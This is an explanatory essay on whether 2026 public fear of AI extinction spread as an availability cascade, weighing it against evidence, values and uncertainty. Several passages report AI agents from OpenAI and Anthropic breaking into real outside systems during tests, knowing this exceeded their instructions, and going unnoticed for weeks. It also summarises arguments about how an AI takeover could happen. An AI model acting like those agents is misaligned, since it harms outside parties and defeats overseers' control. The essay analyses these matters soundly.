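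The theory fits Coxon poorly. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Saying that a company has no clear plan for controlling its own product also seems unlikely to help sell the company. In any case, someone can be sincere and still be an availability entrepreneur.

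However, campaigning doesn't explain the timing. Determined campaigners can repeat a message for years without starting a cascade, as Yudkowsky did. Working out how much the preparation contributed in September would require tracing how the post spread in its first few hours and estimating how far it would have gone without the newspaper story and the friendly accounts.

### Whether repetition strengthened the belief

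The last part of the definition, belief that grows with repetition, is the most important and has the least evidence behind it. Nobody appears to have measured whether repetition increased belief in AI extinction in September 2026.

The closest evidence comes from online experiments that political scientists at the University of Zurich ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read about its present harms or benefits. According to SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), the headlines about catastrophic risks increased fear of catastrophe, but participants still worried more about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs. This shows that media coverage can raise fear of AI catastrophe, but not that repeated coverage raises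 it further or that the fear lasts.

Repetition changed the claim itself. Coxon said that people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, worries that retelling turns such a warning into a date. Readers could also merge Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's 10 per cent, although Hubinger was speaking of the next ten years, which end well after 2030. Hubinger later explained that he considered today's models low risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Someone who heard only that an Anthropic scientist gives humanity a one-in-ten chance of dying by 2030 would believe something more frightening than either man had said.

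Repeated surveys of the same people would help most in testing for a cascade. A poll that questions a new sample each time can show that worry rose, but not who changed their minds. Researchers who return to the same people can compare those who encountered a claim about AI risk once with those who encountered it many times. They would have to account for how worried each person was at the start, because people who are already frightened of AI read more about its risks.

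### New evidence as a rival explanation

People may have become more afraid in September because they had learned that AI models had broken into real systems. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The company had mistakenly left its tests connected to the internet, and it attributed the intrusions to the models' reckless reasoning, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

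Coxon told Axios that such incidents were evidence for his warning, but in the thread he argued instead that the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American companies to slow down more achievable, as translated in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, a Croatian news report. Lambert thinks the incidents, together with a striking result in mathematics, explain why this warning spread when earlier ones had died out. By his account, the public had become ready to believe that AI mattered, and fear then made the warning spread.

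Slovic's idea of signal value supports this explanation. AI agents have a short history, like the new reactor in the earlier example, so one intrusion should change people's estimates a good deal. It shows that such systems can attack outsiders without being asked to. Lambert notes that in some cases OpenAI didn't find out for weeks.

But commentators disagree about what the incidents imply about extinction. Lambert thinks the agents were trying to do their assigned task in a way their makers hadn't expected. A reader who replied to him quoted an independent investigation, which found that the agents knew the attack was outside their instructions and that their occasional ethical hesitation very rarely stopped them. Even on the reader's interpretation, breaking into a company's computers is far from killing everyone. Davila Montenegro points out that evidence of a cyberattack can't by itself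 establish the probability of extinction, because someone also has to argue for each step in between. The incidents are good grounds for fearing more intrusions, but they support the fear of extinction less strongly.

The July letter counts against the view that the evidence alone explains the reaction. Insiders signed it after the OpenAI agents had escaped their test, so it combined fresh evidence with far more expert support than Coxon had at first. Yet Lichtenberg found that none of the earlier episodes had produced such an immediate political response from both parties. Defenders of the evidence could answer that people needed time to absorb the news and that further incidents came to light after the letter. They could also say that a cautious request to support tools for pacing AI is easier to ignore than a man who gives up his job and his shares.

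Suppose pollsters had questioned the same thousand people in June, late August and late September. If fear of AI had risen by August, that would suggest the incidents caused it, whereas a rise only in September, mostly among people whose friends were alarmed, would suggest a cascade. The pollsters would also have to ask what each person knew about the intrusions, because Anthropic's fourth disclosure came in the same week as the resignation.

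Both explanations can be true, because people often learn of evidence through alarming reports. *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade*, an opinion piece in South Africa's *The Citizen*, takes Coxon seriously partly because of the July incident, but describes the incident as bots hacking into "a closed AI model". The writer had real evidence for the fear but had received a garbled account of it. Lichtenberg thinks existing anger over data centres made a cascade easier to start.

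### Whether reassurance could spread the same way

Kuran and Sunstein's theory also covers false calm, in which people who suspect a danger keep their suspicions to themselves. Coxon's description of executives who sound calm in public and frightened in private would be an example, if it is accurate. Lichtenberg says that politicians, too, had long avoided the subject of extinction because it wasn't safe to discuss. They may instead have thought it was nonsense, and there is no way to tell without knowing their private opinions.

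Reassurance also relies on examples that come easily to mind. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* recalls "grey goo", the fear that tiny self-copying machines would consume the planet, and the fear of "Frankenfoods", and predicts that people will one day laugh at the AI panic too. These false alarms are a biased sample, because lists of silly panics leave out early warnings that turned out to be right, such as those about asbestos. The column does acknowledge that alarms from the people building the technology are new.

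People can also use the theory that companies spread fear for profit as a reason not to look at the evidence. On the day after the resignation became news, left-leaning critics of AI were "reflexively" saying that the companies were just trying to scare people, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. Someone who distrusts AI companies and sees friends post this explanation may adopt it without knowing anything about Coxon's motives, just as someone else adopts the fear. Lambert expects supporters of faster AI development to use the episode similarly, to dismiss every safety concern as a delusion of "doomers".

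AI companies have reasons to encourage calm as well as fear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the companies worry about how much the public dislikes AI and its data centres. When CBS asked about Coxon, Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. The evidence for a full cascade of reassurance is no stronger than the evidence for one of fear. A cascade of reassurance would also be harder to detect, because people who have stopped worrying rarely post about it.

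People can also become calmer about AI without copying each other. Chapman's researchers found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, although the Marketplace correspondent who reported this couldn't tell whether using AI had reassured them or whether optimists use it more. Someone who has asked a chatbot for recipes every day for two years can easily remember hundreds of harmless conversations. Those conversations are good evidence that asking a chatbot for recipes is safe, but very little evidence of what a more capable system might do when a company sets it to work on its own.

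## What the objections change about judging AI concern

People who call fear of AI a cascade or a panic often claim both that the fear spread because people repeated it and that it is therefore mistaken. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since a cascade can spread a true belief. But learning that a belief spread by cascade does remove one reason for holding it, the number of people who share it. Someone who came to fear extinction only because many others did should return to her earlier estimate of the risk. She has no reason to go lower, because copying a belief doesn't make it less likely to be true.

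Slovic's point about dread, control and fairness counts mainly against the second claim, because a complaint about unfairness can be sound however someone came to hold it. It does little against the first, since people can pick up a grievance from their neighbours as easily as a belief about cancer. Kahan's work bears on the first claim because it gives another explanation of who comes to share a fear. It doesn't show that the fear is correct, since a belief that fits someone's worldview may still be false. AI concern also covers worries as different as electricity bills and human extinction, so an objection that defends one may not apply to another.

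### How people rate AI

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) applied Slovic's method to AI. In the study, 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI researchers each rated a random fifteen of seventy-one short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". On six-point scales, they rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether they would consider it positive or negative if it happened. The table gives the average ratings, converted to a range from −100 to 100.

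| Average rating | Public | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Personally risky | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Useful | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Positive overall | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The public saw more risk and less benefit in AI than the researchers did, and also weighed the two differently. Perceived benefit had about three times as much influence as perceived risk on the researchers' overall judgments, but only about twice as much on the public's. Giving harm more weight than a computer scientist does is not a factual mistake, so Slovic's defence of the public applies here. It doesn't apply to the ratings of likelihood, because dreading an outcome doesn't make a forecast of it accurate. The public thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control than the researchers did, and if both groups used the scale in the same way, at least one of them was wrong.

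Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the German public's answers separately. Risk and benefit together explained 96.4 per cent of the variation in how positively people rated the seventy-one developments, while likelihood had no significant relation to those ratings. The result cannot show whether people neglect the probability of an AI disaster, because respondents were told to assume that each development came true and so were right to ignore how likely it was.

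Another result complicates the case for leaving the forecasts to researchers. Researchers who considered the developments more likely also tended to rate them more positively, with a correlation of 0.39, compared with almost zero among the public. Enthusiasm may have raised some researchers' expectations, as Kahan and Slovic would suspect, or researchers who had watched AI succeed may have had good reasons for both opinions.

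None of the scales measured consent, control or fairness, the qualities most important to Slovic's argument. A high rating for personal risk could reflect any of them, or just a belief that harm is likely. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), a psychometric study of other hazards, suggests that researchers should measure them separately. For half of the hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a factor separate from dread. A person might therefore object strongly to having AI imposed on her without dreading it much, and averages could hide such people. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) makes a similar criticism of nearly all research on AI attitudes, which looks for relationships across a whole population and can miss groups whose worries are related in different ways.

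### Data centres and costs imposed on neighbours

Opposition to data centres, which house the computers that run AI, is a clearer example of concern about a burden that others impose. Reuters (2026) and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 4,531 Americans in June. Fifty-seven per cent said they would oppose a data centre in their community, and 14 per cent said they would accept one nearby. A third agreed that building data centres rapidly was mainly a good thing, and 77 per cent worried that AI would make electricity more expensive.

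*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a March Gallup survey in which 71 per cent opposed a local data centre and 53 per cent a local nuclear power plant. Nuclear power scored far from the other hazards on both dread and unknown risk in Slovic's early research, yet more people opposed data centres, which images of catastrophe are unlikely to explain. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned data centres' use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other economic costs. Worries about AI itself accounted for most of the rest.

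Sunstein's rule works fairly well on these complaints. A regulator can investigate the factual question of whether a data centre will raise its neighbours' bills, but who should pay the increase is a question of fairness. *New Consumer Reports Study Shows Americans Don't Want To Pay* (Corbett, 2026) describes a survey in which half the respondents called it "unacceptable" to pass data centres' costs on to residents. A homeowner who overestimates the increase may still be right that she shouldn't have to pay it.

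But bills may not be the main grievance. According to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), people cared more about what a data centre might do to life in their community than about bills. Gallup's figures also suggest that energy isn't the main issue. Opposition was 26 points higher among people who worried about the quality of the environment than among those who didn't, but only 8 points higher among people who worried about the supply and price of energy.

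Residents can win concessions on such grounds without proving that anyone is in danger. In Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary refused to shrink a planned data-centre campus of about 40,000 acres beside the Great Salt Lake. Within days he agreed to roughly halve it and return excess water to the lake, according to NewsGhana's *Seven In Ten Americans Now Oppose Nearby Data Centers*.

Opposition to data centres has grown fast enough to suggest a cascade. NewsGhana reports that in polls for the news site Heatmap, it rose from 42 per cent in September 2025 to 51 per cent in February 2026 and 71 per cent in May. Lichtenberg says Gallup also saw opinion turn in February and March, but Gallup first asked its question that March, so it had no earlier figure for comparison. People also had more to object to. Reuters cites a count of 710 data centres in operation and another 1,062 planned. Someone who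 learns that a developer wants to build one at the end of her road has a reason to oppose it even if her neighbours have said nothing.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to a local data centre rose from 49 per cent in February and March 2026 to 61 per cent in June and July. Over the same period, the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. So the growing opposition didn't come from a growing fear of AI in general.

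Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54 per cent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 per cent of the heaviest users. But the two groups opposed a local data centre at similar rates, 64 and 60 per cent. Even if the fear of extinction turned out to be a baseless cascade, most of these opponents would still have the same complaints about water, noise and bills.

### Worldview, party and a shared alarm

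Kahan's theory predicts that egalitarians and communitarians will be quick to believe warnings about AI companies, and that individualists will resist them because the warnings would justify controls on business. Researchers have barely tested this. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names individualism and egalitarianism among the cultural influences that matter for AI, and says that research on AI has neglected culture. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) identifies familiarity, trust and privacy as important influences on perceptions of AI risk, but finds little systematic research on how those perceptions form.

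Brauner and colleagues mention a large cross-cultural study that found individual differences shaped views of AI more than culture did. The study used a scheme designed for comparing whole societies. Kahan's worldviews divide people within one country, so they would count as individual differences in that study, and its finding does not clearly count against Kahan.

Political party is a rough substitute for worldview, and several polls in 2026 reported answers by party. The Heatmap figures in the table are for people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024.

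| Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose a local data centre (Gallup, March) | 56 | 39 |
| Oppose a local data centre (Heatmap, May) | 78 | 63 |
| Oppose a local data centre (Reuters/Ipsos, June) | about 67 | about 50 |
| Oppose a local data centre (Annenberg, June–July) | 69 | 54 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July) | 80 | 58 |

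These gaps of 15 to 22 points are small compared with the 64-point gap between liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans over the cause of global warming, even considering that the climate figures compare the two parties' more committed members. About half or more of Republicans oppose a local data centre although Trump's administration has made rapid AI development a priority, so they aren't simply following their party's leader.

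News reports disagree about whether AI unites or divides the parties. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes a poll that found growing concern about AI's environmental impact. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, report that attitudes to data centres became more negative and more polarised within six months. Both reports can be right, because members of both parties can become more worried while the gap between them widens.

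The best-known evidence of agreement about extinction risk is that Senators Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders both expressed alarm in September. Cruz is a conservative Republican and Sanders a socialist, so Kahan's theory would lead us to expect Sanders's alarm but not Cruz's. This counts slightly against a cultural explanation. But two senators are a tiny sample, and they haven't had to agree on a law. Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios, whereas Cruz's remark committed him to no particular law. Kahan thinks people reject a danger when accepting it would justify policies they dislike, so a better test will come when Cruz has to vote on something like Sanders's ban.

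Americans weren't especially divided over global warming in the early 1990s either. The senators' shared alarm mainly shows that concern about extinction isn't yet identified with one political side. People with different worldviews may also have different reasons for alarm. An egalitarian may see reckless companies, while a hierarchist may see machines that no longer obey the people in charge.

If Kahan's theory can explain agreement as easily as division, it needs to predict which will occur. Researchers could have individualists read about either a government ban or a safety technology developed by private companies, then ask them how likely they think extinction from AI is. If Kahan is right, those who read about the ban should give lower estimates, even though neither article contains new evidence about the danger.

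### Consent is a value and 10 per cent is a factual claim

"A few companies are gambling with everyone's life, and nobody else agreed to it" is largely a value judgment, so under Sunstein's rule a government should listen to it. "There is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years" is a factual claim about the future. Values such as distrust of billionaires or love of progress can't justify that figure or any other.

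The complaint about consent depends on there being some real danger, but the chance could be far below 10 per cent. If it were 1 in 10,000, a thousand times smaller, the expected number of deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive would fall from 800 million to 800,000. People would still have a serious complaint against a company that exposed them to that risk without asking. An estimate of the risk from AI could therefore be too high by far more than the 26-fold gap in the Alar dispute, and the complaint would still be serious.

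In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues warn against this style of reasoning, comparing it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, even the most far-fetched story about it outweighs every other problem. Counting only the people now alive avoids this problem, because 8 billion is finite. At a chance of 1 in a trillion, expected deaths would be less than 0.01, and nobody would need to act. So the probability still matters a good deal, and a case for acting needs a reason to think it is nearer 1 in 10,000 than 1 in a trillion.

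The two claims also call for different remedies. In the dam example, the company could answer much of the residents' complaint by paying them to move. Nobody can move away from a danger to the whole species, and compensation would arrive too late. People could consent only through their governments, with legislatures deciding what companies may build. That would answer part of the complaint even if the danger stayed the same, though legislators would still need some idea of how large the danger is to decide well.

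### Researchers on both sides

In the Alar scare, an environmental group raised the alarm and a government agency told the public that the group's estimate was too high. Many of the people raising the alarm about AI build it themselves. Axios collected some of their estimates, which differ more than they seem to.

| Person | Estimate | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
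| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction according to Axios, "catastrophe" according to Lichtenberg |
| Elon Musk | As high as 20% | Not specified |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |

Only Hubinger's figure has a date. Things could go really badly and still leave billions of people alive, so Amodei's 25 per cent isn't a higher estimate of the danger Hubinger described.

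Other researchers think such fears are exaggerated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used AI models to break down the arguments guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, a long-form interview show that often covers AI. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect.

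For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree over how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Guests who disagreed about AI companions, by contrast, were more often divided over values and what counts as a genuine human connection.

This supports treating extinction as a factual question under Sunstein's rule. It doesn't refute Kahan, because he expects people with different values to disagree about facts. The researchers analysed what guests said, which may not be what led the guests to their opinions. The AI models also had to infer premises that speakers left unstated, although two people checked the results for thirty speakers.

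The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* shows that concern among AI developers extends well beyond a few outspoken people. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI's chief scientist was among the signatories. But only people who agree with a letter sign it, and these signatories asked for help with pacing AI development, which someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent could support as readily as someone who puts it at 20.

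The German study is closer to a proper survey, and the researchers it surveyed thought the destruction of humanity less likely than the public did. But Brauner and colleagues recruited these researchers through their own contacts and publicly listed addresses. Most of the 119 worked in Germany, and eleven claimed only basic knowledge of AI. The paper first appeared in 2024, so it also predates the break-ins by AI agents in July 2026.

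Brauner and colleagues also cite a survey of AI experts published in 2016, in which a third thought the arrival of superintelligence would be bad or extremely bad. None of this evidence shows what AI researchers as a whole now believe about extinction.

Sceptics add that experts can be swayed by the people around them. Richards and colleagues, who include AI researchers at Google and at universities in Montreal, note that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They were responding to a one-sentence statement from 2023, signed by some of the field's leading figures, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They considered extinction extremely unlikely because an AI that killed everyone would cut off its own supply of power and computer chips, unless machines already ran the whole economy, from mines to factories. They argued that people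 would see such automation coming and could step in at each stage.

They also inferred that most AI researchers privately considered the danger remote, since the researchers kept working and probably didn't want strict regulation. The July letter weakens this inference. Its signatories stayed in their jobs while asking the government to help make slower development possible, perhaps because they thought rival companies would carry on without them.

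The argument about group influence applies to an Anthropic employee whose colleagues talk about extinction, but also to a Google executive or a professor who finds such talk embarrassing, since they have colleagues too. It is better to examine the arguments themselves. The claim that people could step in at each stage depends on their noticing in time. OpenAI took weeks to discover some of its agents' break-ins, which is a reason to doubt that they would, though a factory run entirely by machines would be much harder to overlook than a hacked server.

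Disagreement among experts is also a problem for Sunstein's programme. He wanted specialists to protect policy from popular mistakes, but a government that followed Hubinger would act very differently from one that followed LeCun, and officials who are not specialists would have to choose between them. The officials' own worldviews could easily affect whom they trusted, as Kahan would expect.

### A danger with no past cases

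The scientists who argued over Alar could start with tumours in mice, but human extinction has never happened, so there is no record from which to calculate how often AI causes it. The absence of disaster so far is weak evidence about the risk. A 10 per cent risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1 per cent a year, which would leave a 96 per cent chance of getting through four years safely. If the yearly risk were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 99.96 per cent. Four safe years are almost equally likely under either estimate, and people mostly fear future systems anyway.

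Axios says that among AI researchers, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Most people will take it as something more like an aircraft's measured failure rate. Estimates based on so little evidence can also change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an evening at Harvard with a talk and a two-sided conversation about AI. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who were least familiar with the subject changed their minds most.

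The paper suggests that the audience had updated its beliefs, since people whose estimates rose more also tended to become more confident. But a persuasive speaker could also raise both estimates and confidence. People who attend such an event are also unlikely to be typical of the public. The result shows that a few hours of conversation can change an estimate substantially, but not whether the new estimate is more accurate.

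Sunstein addresses this problem himself in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, describes situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and on what basis anyone could answer. He calls the question rhetorical. If he is right, an estimate of 10 per cent is neither an expression of values nor a mistake that officials can correct, because neither they nor the people who say the risk is practically zero would have a better figure to offer.

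In this article, Sunstein quotes a passage by the economist John Maynard Keynes that describes something very similar to a cascade, though Sunstein doesn't call the fear of AI one. Keynes observed that when people know their own judgment is worthless, they try to copy the majority, who may be copying them. People also assume the future will resemble the past. Sunstein's example of this second habit is someone who expects AI to be safe because earlier inventions did no horrific harm. Both habits give people false comfort when nobody knows the odds, so alarm and reassurance can each spread without much evidence.

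A government that can't estimate the odds can follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Lawfare presents AI as a prime case for the rule. Sunstein is more cautious. He draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made sense when people can't judge the probabilities, the alternatives could lead to disaster, and people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk.

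The last condition is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 57 per cent of people expected AI to benefit medical research and only 16 per cent expected harm, so the public doesn't regard all of those gains as trivial. A society that spent whatever it took to prevent one unlikely disaster might also have nothing left to address far more likely dangers.

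Sunstein therefore proposes comparing how bad the worst case is with how much a society would lose by preventing it. Officials can often make this comparison roughly without knowing the probabilities. He thinks true Knightian uncertainty is rare, but that the world faces some cases now. When catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, and he names AI among his examples. He accepts that this may lead to too many precautions, but thinks such measures would help people sleep better.

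That may surprise readers who know him only as a critic of public fear, though it fits the Anti-Catastrophe Principle in *Laws of Fear*. His other recent work on AI is mostly about different subjects. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Sunstein (2025) considers how AI could help consumers make better choices. Scaling Laws' *Cass Sunstein on What AI Can and Cannot Do* (2025) introduces his book *Imperfect Oracle*, about what AI can and can't predict.

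Sunstein's comparison doesn't support every precaution equally. A ban on superintelligence would, while it lasted, prevent any medical discoveries that only such a system could make. The July letter asked for tools to slow AI development. Building them would cost something, but society would lose few of AI's benefits unless a government or the companies used them.
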